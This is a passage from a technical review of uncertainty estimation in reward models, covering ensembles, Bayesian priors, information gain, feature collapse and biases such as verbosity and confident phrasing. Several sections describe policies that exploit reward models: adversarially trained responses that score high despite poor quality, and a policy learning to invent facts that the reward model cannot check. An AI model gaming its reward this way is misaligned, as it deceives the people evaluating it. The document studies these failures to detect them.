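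The Spearman correlation between the ensemble's variance and this error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving note that a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 percent of the variance in the error. Bootstrapping helped slightly, but not significantly. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, much as in the invented example, but here its uncertainty did carry some information about errors.

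The result of 0.36 is better than it looks, since even correct variances gave only 0.54 in the example above. How much better a perfect method could have done depends on how unevenly the training data covered the test summaries. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of ensemble members might be enough, but going from three members to 42 already reduces the relative sampling error of each variance from 100 percent to 22 percent, so adding more would probably help only modestly.

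They suspect that the members all started from the same pretrained model and therefore agreed too closely. They propose pretraining several smaller language models instead, but they didn't test such an ensemble, so their explanation is untested. They studied only summarisation. In earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement had improved learning in about three quarters of a set of simulated-control and Atari tasks.

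### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ* compared the ensemble of heads, the adapter ensemble, the Bayesian linear head and dropout on more recent models. It used generic Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The adapter ensemble and dropout need more computation, so it tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, then also trained on Skywork's preference data (about 77,000 pairs) and the data for Tulu 3 (about 273,000). All final results are for RewardBench.

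Its main measures begin with an interval around the reward of each response. A prediction is confident if the two intervals in a pair don't overlap. The confident true rate, $\mathrm{CT}$, is the share of all test pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident false rate, $\mathrm{CF}$, is the share that it ranks wrongly but confidently. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, the ranking score is

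$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-a)+\alpha a}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, and ignores overall accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, the score equals $\mathrm{CT} - \mathrm{CF}$. *RewardUQ* sets $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise.

This choice still gives a lot of weight to accuracy. In the invented example, flagging every lease leaves a confident true rate of 0.675 and a confident false rate of 0.075, for a score of 0.60. A model that is 90 percent accurate but has no uncertainty estimate, and so is always confident, would score 0.62. The original, uninformative flags would score 0.32, less than the 0.40 the same model would score without flags.

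No method was consistently best, and the project's summary concludes that the choice of base model matters most. That conclusion partly reflects accuracy, since Skywork models had higher confident true rates than generic Qwen models but also ranked more pairs correctly. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

The confident rates also depend on the width of the intervals. *RewardUQ* extended them by two standard deviations on either side for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but by half a standard deviation for the linear head. A wider interval lowers both confident rates, so we can't tell from the rates alone which method's standard deviations are better. Plotting the two rates against each other for a range of widths would allow a fairer comparison.

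*RewardUQ* reports the expected calibration error and a similar error for the bounds on preference probabilities. The bound error counts only cases where the observed frequency in a bin lies above the average upper bound or below the average lower bound, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score zero. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, although the bound error of the ensemble of heads rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *RewardUQ* suggests overfitting as the cause. Such low errors rule out gross miscalibration on average, but the invented example would pass the same test.

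RewardBench differs from the training data in topic, style and difficulty at once, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of extrapolation. A controlled test would change one property, keep the others fixed and measure whether uncertainty rose with error. *RewardUQ* also leaves out reinforcement learning, to avoid mixing the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the effects of policy training. Its scores therefore don't show whether the flags would still track error when a policy searches for high rewards.

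### Tests on shifted inputs

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads both responses together and predicts the reward gap directly, so the prediction contains no arbitrary constant. The model's final layer is linear in a large number of random cosine features, and they computed the posterior covariance with the full logistic weights. The feature vector has nearly the same length for every input, so every pair has nearly the same prior variance. Ranking pairs by decreasing posterior variance is therefore almost the same as ranking them by increasing information gain. This means the experiment also provides evidence about information gain, although it treats the network below the final layer as fixed.

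They trained on preferences from HelpSteer 2 and tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, with p-values below $10^{-29}$ and $10^{-136}$. These p-values rule out chance, but the relationship could still be weak, because with 3,000 pairs a correlation of −0.2 is enough for a p-value of about $10^{-29}$. Average uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on HelpSteer 2, even among pairs with similar predicted gaps, so the increase wasn't merely due to the benchmark pairs having smaller gaps.

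Xu and colleagues also sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model to judge, which raised accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, since choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would probably beat it too.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately produced a much stronger shift. They relabelled HelpSteer 2 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard, and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in random seed. They then trained a policy to write responses that one of the two scored above average and the other scored as low as possible. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the policy's responses.

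Neither number measures how well disagreement tracks error. The gold score measures quality, and a reward model can underrate a good response as easily as overrate a bad one. Disagreement could therefore track the size of errors perfectly on ordinary responses and still not correlate with quality. The −0.05 correlation does show that penalising disagreement would not reliably favour better responses there, as Bukharin and colleagues conclude.

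The −0.70 correlation is partly a result of the search. The attacked model gave shifted and ordinary responses similar scores. If it had given every shifted response the same score, and the second model had always scored them lower, disagreement would have risen only when the second model's score fell. The −0.70 would then mean only that the second model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the gold scores. The search also avoided responses that both models overrated, so the test provides no evidence about errors they share.

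The results still show that two models with the same pretraining can disagree strongly on extreme inputs. Bukharin and colleagues wrote four attacks for each test prompt and kept the one with the greatest disagreement. The attacked model scored every one of these above average, while their gold scores were all about two standard deviations or more below average. A policy trained on the reward for three times the length that gave the best performance produced such responses for only 1.3 percent of test prompts. The attacks are therefore much more extreme than the responses ordinary overoptimisation usually produced in the same setting.

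Sun and colleagues compared their model's uncertainty on chat prompts and on unfamiliar datasets, which tested whether uncertainty tracks familiarity rather than error. A more direct test would use their RewardBench results, where the model ranked 96.4 percent of ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 50.2 percent of the hard ones. A useful uncertainty estimate should distinguish correct from incorrect rankings across the two groups.

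They also reversed a growing share of the training labels. Their model's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell again, while an ensemble and a model with several output heads did not show this pattern. A measure of aleatoric uncertainty should behave this way, but an accurate posterior would do nearly the opposite, because evenly split labels narrow it most. The ensemble's failure on this test is therefore not evidence that it detects extrapolation poorly.

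Error detection can get worse as inputs shift. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images that a network divided into regions. The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.765 on clean images to 0.648 under a mild shift and 0.655 under a strong one. The overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 0.764 to 0.517 and then 0.186. Under the strong shift, most pixels were wrong, so discarding the uncertain ones helped little. The study recommends monitoring both average uncertainty and error detection on a small labelled sample from deployment, which would suit reward models too.

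The best method can also change with the model. For the computer-use agents, rankings of uncertainty methods correlated at 0.79 on average between datasets for the same model, but at 0.69 between models on the same dataset. A developer who changes a reward model's base model should therefore compare the methods again.

### Testing the information gain itself

A test of the information gain has to take the prior into account. The gap $(0,0.2)$ has a gain of zero but only a small expected error, while $(3,0)$ has a gain of 1.20 and a much larger one. A rank correlation with the raw error would penalise the gain for being right about both. If the posterior is correct, the squared error of a predicted gap relative to its prior variance has the expected value

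$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(g_{\text{true}}-m_n)^2}{v_0}\right] = \frac{v_n}{v_0} = e^{-2\,\mathrm{IG}}.$$

The expected ratio is 0.09 for both $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, 0.55 for $(1,1)$, and 1 for both $(0,1)$ and $(0,0.2)$. A developer can group test pairs by gain and compare each group's average ratio with the expected ratio.

Gleave and Irving's oracle design provides the true gaps. The developer leaves one topic out of the training set and draws the training labels from an oracle's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the oracle and the trained model share a reward scale. If the average ratio on the omitted topic is well below the prediction, the model extrapolates better than its prior implies and the flags are too cautious. If the ratio is well above the prediction, the calculation overstates how much the model learned from the comparisons. The mean-field posterior for two features that always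 occurred together would clearly fail this test, because it predicts a ratio of 0.09 for $(1,-1)$ when the correct value is 1.

Thousands of pairs from one withheld topic may amount to very few independent observations. In the two-feature model, every pair that differs by $(0,1)$ has the same error because they all depend on the same unknown weight. Even with a correct posterior, the ratio for that single weight would fall between 0.001 and 5 in 95 percent of cases. Averaging over 20 topics with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about 0.32, and 200 such topics would be needed to reduce it to 0.1.

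## Why neural networks give false flags and miss real ones

Some false or missed flags come from approximating the posterior, as when a mean-field approximation loses a correlation. Others remain even with an exact posterior, because they come from the prior, the features, the labels or the information the model receives. More computation doesn't fix these, so a developer whose flags don't track error has to find out which cause is responsible.

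### Priors that ignore distance

Bayesian inference alone doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian neural network, one with a posterior over its weights, will grow uncertain away from its training data, though many people expect it to. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show this with a thought experiment in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose the model can express only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$ over a limited range. Once the observations have ruled out $h$, the posterior puts all its probability on $g$, so no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs far outside the range.

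If the two functions were equally probable at the start, the entropy drops by 0.69 nats at every input, and a check based on information gain flags nothing. Flagging nothing is correct if $g$ holds everywhere. If the true function matches $g$ inside the range but differs outside it, the predictions outside are wrong and the check still doesn't flag them. Information gain measures only how far the data narrowed the set of functions the prior allowed, so it doesn't show whether the prior left out the true function.

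A linear head has the same weakness, which is why $(30,0)$ has a gain of 1.20 in the two-feature example. A Gaussian process can avoid it, depending on its kernel, the function that gives the prior covariance between the predictions at two inputs. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this covariance depends only on distance:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

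It falls towards zero once the distance is well beyond the length scale $\ell$. D'Angelo and Henning write the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ as

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on $x_*$. The first term is the prior variance, which is the same everywhere. The sum is large only near training inputs, much like a density estimate that places a small bump on every data point. Uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data.

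To compare the two priors, suppose the reward depends only on formality, and the 40 evenly split comparisons are between summaries with formality 0 and 1. The RBF prior here has variance 1 and length scale 1.

| Gap between formality 0 and | Gain with a linear prior (nats) | Gain with an RBF prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

The last gain isn't quite zero because the comparisons provide some information about the summary with formality 0, which is one side of the gap.

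Most neural networks use neither kernel. Many use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Infinitely wide ReLU networks correspond to Gaussian processes, so D'Angelo and Henning could compute their posteriors exactly. On a small dataset with two clusters, the uncertainty followed the data much less closely than with the RBF kernel. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave similar results, so approximate inference didn't cause the mismatch.

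D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons for these errors. The ReLU kernel's prior variance changes from input to input, and they found no relation between the kernel's covariance for two inputs and the distance between them. Information gain divides by the prior variance, which corrects for its unevenness, but this can't correct for a covariance that doesn't fall with distance.

They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This compares two extreme cases, so it shows that the uncertainties overlap but not how often. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that the experiments in their earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, cover only low-dimensional problems. The density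 argument for the RBF kernel also weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and language models have thousands of features.

One remedy is an architecture that behaves like an RBF kernel, such as one with cosine activations. The reward model of Xu, Lu and colleagues uses random cosine features for this purpose. But an RBF prior stays uncertain because it generalizes so little from one input to another. If formality has a constant effect, the low gains in the last column would flag predictions that a linear model gets right.

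D'Angelo and Henning see a general trade-off between generalising well and staying uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel reduced the squared error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the training range. This trade-off matters more for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for recognising wrong predictions, because the confident predictions outside the range are correct if the function is periodic. If it isn't, those predictions may be wrong, and uncertainty computed under the periodic prior can't reveal the error.

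To test for this problem, D'Angelo and Henning suggest sampling inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. For a reward model, a developer could generate many pairs of responses, keep those with the highest gains and read them. With a linear head, some would probably be extreme texts like $(30,0)$.

### Weights that never leave the prior

Uncertainty that remains after training can make predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain a surprising earlier result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44 percent of heavily pixelated test images correctly, compared with 69 percent for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.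 On clean images, the Bayesian network was more accurate than the MAP solution by over 5 percent.

Their explanation starts with a lemma. Suppose an input feature is zero in every training example, and the prior treats one of its first-layer weights, $w$, as independent of all the other weights, $W'$. Since $w$ only ever multiplies zero, it has no effect on the likelihood, and the posterior factorises:

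$$p(W', w \mid D) = p(W' \mid D)\,p(w).$$

In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. The training data don't affect a dead pixel's weight $w$, so the posterior for $w$ is exactly its prior. The MAP solution sets these weights to zero, where the prior density is highest, while each posterior sample gives them random values. If noise brightens the border of a test image, the sampled networks multiply that noise by random weights and pass the result to the next layer.

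Averaging over many samples doesn't remove this effect. If a dead pixel's weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the pixel takes the value 1, a ReLU unit with no other input outputs 1 or 0, so its average output is 0.5. With the MAP weight of zero, it outputs 0.

The result extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a plane, the weights keep their prior in the direction perpendicular to it. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian network was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The result also fits how Bayesian networks responded to different types of corruption. Random noise, which tends to break linear dependencies, hurt them badly,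 while rotating or shifting an image, which tends to preserve those dependencies, did less harm.

The diagnostic is correct here. The weight of a dead pixel, like the weight on the termination clause in the two-feature example, has zero information gain because the data contain no information about it. The damage came from averaging predictions over such weights. Developers avoid it if they score responses with the MAP solution and use the posterior only for flags. They also avoid it if they use a linear head with a Gaussian posterior, because the average prediction then equals the prediction at the average weights.

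The flags can still be unhelpful. The MAP solution classified most of the pixelated images correctly, so rejecting every flagged image would have discarded many good predictions. People know that a bright speck in the corner doesn't change a digit, but a standard Gaussian prior doesn't include that knowledge. Similarly, a reward model might flag a response for a stray formatting mark that never appeared in the comparisons. The flag would be correct given the prior, but the prior would poorly describe what readers care about.

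Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, EmpCov, that includes more of this knowledge. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small, so the weights stay close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. EmpCov made the Bayesian networks more accurate on most corruptions and often competitive with deep ensembles, although they still did worse than the MAP solution on contrast changes.

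The same prior would make extrapolation harder to detect, because it assumes that features that never varied in training don't matter. In the two-feature example, suppose the prior variance stays at 1 for formality but drops to 0.01 for the termination clause. The gain for $(0,1)$ is still zero, but the gain for $(1,1)$ rises from 0.30 to 1.15 nats, even though no comparison concerned the clause. A developer who wants such a prior for prediction should use a separate, broader one to compute the flags.

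### Features that merge different texts

If the encoder, the part of the network below the final layer, gives two texts the same features, no posterior over the final layer can distinguish them. In feature collapse, the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) presents this as a reason distances in feature space can fail to capture epistemic uncertainty.

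Collapse can happen because nothing in training prevents it. A network that has never had to separate certain inputs may map them to representations it already uses for others, as *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) explains. Good accuracy doesn't rule out collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where networks with and without collapsed features performed equally well on the test set.

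The earlier network that represents a termination clause only as formal wording is an example of collapse, and its high gain hides the extrapolation. If mentioning the clause changes no features, the feature difference is zero and the gain is undefined. Mahalanobis distance can't help because it uses the same features. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in feature space, it is impossible in principle to tell them apart in that space.

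The usual remedy is to make the encoder $h$ roughly preserve distances. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires that

$$L_1\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,d(x,x')$$

for all pairs of inputs, where $d$ is a distance between inputs and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing together, while the upper bound keeps the features from overreacting to meaningless changes.

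Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can satisfy both bounds. Suppose a block computes $x + u(x)$, and the output of $u$ never changes by more than $c$ times the change in its input, with $c < 1$. The block then multiplies distances by at least $1-c$ and at most $1+c$. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold.

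*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) found that this argument doesn't apply to the networks researchers use in practice. Researchers usually let $c$ exceed 1 because that works better, but doing so removes the guarantee. The paper proves a weaker property, that under fairly mild conditions residual blocks preserve distances between smoothed versions of their input images. Based on experiments with image classifiers, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. Also training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

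These results may not carry over to reward models. Two lease summaries can differ by a few words that matter a great deal to a tenant, so a network could satisfy a constraint on distances between word vectors and still lose almost all of the difference in meaning. Language models already have residual connections, and pretraining encourages features that distinguish a termination clause from formal wording. How often these features collapse during reward training is an open question.

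A developer can check whether a particular property has collapsed. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* suggests withholding data with a chosen feature, retraining on the rest and evaluating the retrained model. For a reward model, the developer could also train a simple classifier on stored feature vectors to recognise summaries that mention the termination clause. If the classifier succeeds on the pretrained model's features but fails on features from after reward training, training on the comparisons has erased the distinction.

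### Larger models and shrinking disagreement

Even when the features are adequate, ensemble members may agree more as they get larger, and developers could mistake this agreement for evidence that the predictions are reliable. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse and derives it for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member averages the predictions of $M$ independently trained networks, the members approach the same average as $M$ grows, and their disagreement goes to zero.

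Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as an implicit ensemble because its layers average over many units. In his experiments, small networks trained on MNIST disagreed less with each other as he widened them, even on unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Yet their disagreement became slightly better at separating the digits from pictures of clothing. Because disagreement fell on both kinds of image, a threshold set on a smaller model would fail on a wider one, even though ranking images by disagreement still worked.

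He also divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured the disagreement between groups. As the groups grew, this disagreement fell and detection of unfamiliar images became somewhat worse. Part of the fall arises simply because the variance among $S$ independent members, when computed by dividing by $S$, is on average $(S-1)/S$ of the true value. This fraction drops from 96 percent with 24 single networks to 50 percent with two groups of 12.

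As a remedy, Kirsch extracts smaller models from a large one. In one experiment, he learned ten masks that each keep a different part of a wide network. The ensemble they formed recovered most of the disagreement found among ten separately trained networks, but its overall predictive entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's. Kirsch calls the results for large pretrained vision models mixed but promising, and says they don't prove that implicit ensembling is the cause.

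If Kirsch's explanation is right, the information gain should degrade less than the raw variance. Averaging 16 independent members would reduce the variance for $(0,1)$ from 1 to 0.0625, which is below a single model's 0.091 for the well-covered $(1,0)$. But averaging 16 untrained members reduces the prior variance by the same factor, so the gain for $(0,1)$ is still zero. Kirsch measured only trained networks, so his experiments don't show whether width has the same effect before and after training.

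Researchers have since found other ways for disagreement to vanish. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, when the training objective determines a single best predictor, an ensemble's disagreement goes to zero with enough training, even if the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The proof doesn't cover ensembles that start from samples of the prior and stay anchored to them, which is another reason to use anchoring. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that networks with different weights computed nearly the same function. It attributes this partly to smoothing across neighbouring nodes, so disagreement can collapse even when the model isn't very large.

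How disagreement is measured also matters. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) shows that when aleatoric uncertainty is low, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible, so the two measures depend on each other. A related problem, especially for confident reward models, is that ensemble members can disagree widely about the reward gap but very little about the label. For example, if two members predict reward gaps of 4 and 8, their preference probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997, and their disagreement about the label is only 0.006 nats.

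Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide the most relevant reply to Kirsch, since they measured how disagreement changes with size in language models. They divide a model's avoidable error into two parts. If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the ensemble and $E$ the loss that no model could avoid, then

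$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The visible part is the gain from pooling the members' predictions, which depends on how much they disagree. The invisible part includes errors that all the members share, for instance because none is large enough to represent the right answer.

As models grew, the avoidable error that shows up as ensemble disagreement (the visible part) shrank more slowly than the avoidable error that doesn't (the invisible part). In one family of models, the visible part fell in proportion to $N^{-0.152}$ and the invisible part to $N^{-0.256}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would keep 70 percent of the visible part and 55 percent of the invisible part. If disagreement accounted for 20 percent of the avoidable error in the smaller model, it would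 account for about 24 percent in the larger one. Falling disagreement can therefore mean that the models have improved, and an ensemble can reveal a larger share of the remaining avoidable error even as its members agree more closely.

The exact shares depend on $E$, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could only estimate, and their experiments tested next-word prediction rather than rewards. They also found that ensemble members disagree much less when they share most of their training. Branching halfway through training removes about 63 percent of the disagreement. Low-rank adapters added late in training disagreed two to four times less than full networks branched at the same point.

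An ensemble of adapters on one pretrained reward model misses most of the uncertainty that would appear if each member were pretrained separately. Its information gain can still measure how much the adapters learned from the new comparisons.

### Data that settle the reward on the wrong thing

A high gain means the comparisons narrowed a prediction, but they can narrow it to the wrong value. Suppose annotators compare 40 pairs of equally good summaries that differ in length, and choose the longer one in 36 of them. With a prior variance of 1, the trained weight on length is about 1.78 and its gain is 0.89 nats. Ten times as many comparisons with the same bias raise the gain to 1.83 nats. The check correctly shows that the data determine the effect of length, even though length should have no effect.

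The check does better if length and quality merely occur together in the training data. When the features represent both, the comparisons don't reveal which one annotators cared about. A pair in which the better response is shorter then has a gain near zero under an exact posterior, as $(1,-1)$ does in the example with correlated features. The check loses this protection if the encoder represents only length.

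Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found several such biases in five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. Using problems from GSM8K, they measured how often each model preferred a concise correct answer to a wrong one, and how often it preferred a verbose correct answer to a wrong one. An older model rewarded verbosity, usually preferring the verbose correct answers to the wrong ones but doing no better than chance when the correct answers were concise. Several newer models penalised verbosity instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

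All five models also preferred confident-sounding wrong answers to ones that admitted doubt. When a correct answer began by expressing uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Fein and colleagues didn't measure epistemic uncertainty, so their results don't show how many of these errors would have gone unflagged. But the models learned from large sets of comparisons in which length and confident phrasing vary constantly, so high gains are likely.

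Their remedy finds a direction $p$ in feature space that separates, say, verbose from concise answers, and removes it from every feature vector:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - (p^\top z)\,p.$$

The correction reduced the biases for length and expressed uncertainty without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, persisted, as did preferences for the style of particular language models.

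After such a correction, developers have to recompute the gain with the new feature vectors, because removing a bias can leave a prediction that depends only on the prior. If they removed formality in the two-feature example, the difference $(1,1)$ would become $(0,1)$, and its gain would fall from 0.30 to zero.

A reward model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the true reward. Misspecification can produce the same confident mistakes even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose annotators like moderately formal summaries best. They all prefer a summary with formality 1 to one with formality 0 in 20 comparisons, and to one with formality 2 in another 20. Every feature difference is $(1,0)$, and the more formal summary wins exactly half the time, so a linear head receives the same data as in the original two-feature example. It learns a weight of zero with a gain of 1.20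 and predicts a probability of 0.5 for comparisons on which the annotators were unanimous.

Collecting 40 more of the same comparisons would raise the gain to 1.52 and leave the predictions unchanged. But checking predictions within groups of the existing training pairs would expose the mistake. If the model's probabilities were right, all 20 annotators in the first group would agree on formality 1 only about once in a million times. Adding squared formality as a feature would fix the problem.

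### Variables the model lacks

A reward model's uncertainty estimate can't reflect a variable that is missing from the model's input. Suppose a model scores lease summaries without access to the leases, which the annotators could read. The annotators preferred a summary that stated the rent to a vaguer one with probability 0.9 if the stated rent was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. If 90 percent of the stated rents were correct, the model can only learn the average probability, 0.82.

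With enough comparisons, the posterior becomes very narrow around 0.82, and the model treats the remaining variation between correct and incorrect rents as aleatoric noise. If a policy then learns to invent rents, the true preference probability falls to 0.1, but the predicted reward and its information gain don't change because the text has the same features. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, but giving the model the lease would.

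Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested uncertainty as a warning signal in a setting with missing information, though not with a reward model. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could sense only through distance readings. A planner compared routes using a learned model of the environment. Wang applied different penalties to the routes and counted how many of 200 runs ended in a collision. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting collisions.

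| Penalty based on | Collisions, no penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision probability learned from past runs | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Penalising uncertainty did not make the robot safer, and it is unclear whether it made the robot less safe. Treated as independent samples, 26 and 34 percent of 200 runs differ by only about 1.7 standard errors. Wang made the comparison more precise by running the same 200 layouts under every penalty, but the significance test he reports compares uncertainty with the learned collision probability rather than with no penalty.

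Uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.108 with closeness to an obstacle, and the correlation was −0.06 near moving obstacles. Wang explains that a moving obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has sensed it, so model uncertainty can be low where a collision is likely. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little data, and the penalty pushed the robot away from those areas.

This is evidence that uncertainty and danger can occur in different places, which is a separate problem from missing variables. A model with complete information could predict a collision with no uncertainty. A direct test of a missing variable's effect would change that variable while keeping the model's observations the same. Wang's second environment is a pendulum with unobserved damping, but the experiment compares accurate and inaccurate models rather than uncertainty estimates.

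Wang recommends checking any warning signal against real outcomes and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUROC is below 0.65. The same check applies equally to reward models, although these cut-offs come from one navigation task. Even Gleave and Irving's largest ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.36, only just above the correlation cut-off. When the outcome can't be measured directly, Wang suggests training a small model on past failures, as with the learned collision probability. For lease summaries, people would have to check some of the stated rents against the leases.

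### Tests for each cause

The same symptom can have several causes, so it is worth running more than one of these tests.

| Cause | Symptom | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior ignores distance | High gain for pairs far from the training data | Generate many pairs, keep those with the highest gains and compare them with the training pairs |
| Weights stay at a prior that is too broad | Flags on pairs that the MAP solution ranks correctly | Add a harmless change that never occurred in training, and see whether the flag appears while the ranking stays correct |
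| Feature collapse | Undefined gain, or high gain for a property absent from training | Train a simple classifier to recognise the property from the features, before and after reward training |
| Disagreement shrinks with model size | Lower variance in larger models without a matching fall in error | Measure variance before and after training at several sizes, and compare it with error on a withheld topic |
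| The comparisons reward the wrong property | High gain and consistent errors | Vary length or phrasing while keeping correctness fixed |
| The model can't represent the true reward | High gain, with poor predictions even on training pairs | Compare predicted and observed preferences within groups of training pairs |
| A variable is missing from the input | High gain, with errors that depend on facts outside the text | Have people check those facts, and compare error rates for texts with similar features |

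## What to do with a flagged input

A flag marks a predicted reward as unreliable but doesn't supply a better one. The developer can lower the reward, leave the input out of the decision, ask a stronger model or collect labels. The best choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether anyone can find the right answer in time.

### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) develops the cautious option for a simulated robot. A designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She writes a reward for these terrains and tests it on maps that contain no others. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5 percent lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that optimises it literally may drive straight through the lava.

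Their remedy is to treat the reward she wrote, $\tilde w$, as evidence about the reward she intended, $w^*$. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training maps:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals when the robot follows $\tilde w$ on those maps, and $\eta$ measures how reliably designers choose well. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward she could have written. The lava weight drops out of the likelihood, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, its posterior equals its prior. It is in the same position as the termination clause in the two-feature example, with an information gain of zero.

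Knowing that an input is flagged doesn't yet change the robot's behaviour. A planner that maximises expected reward acts as if the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw several settings of the weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case. One version finds the worst setting for the whole path, and the other finds it separately for each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it worked better because it can use a different sampled setting for each terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single setting that is bad for every terrain at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both versions as ways to compute a risk-averse policy.

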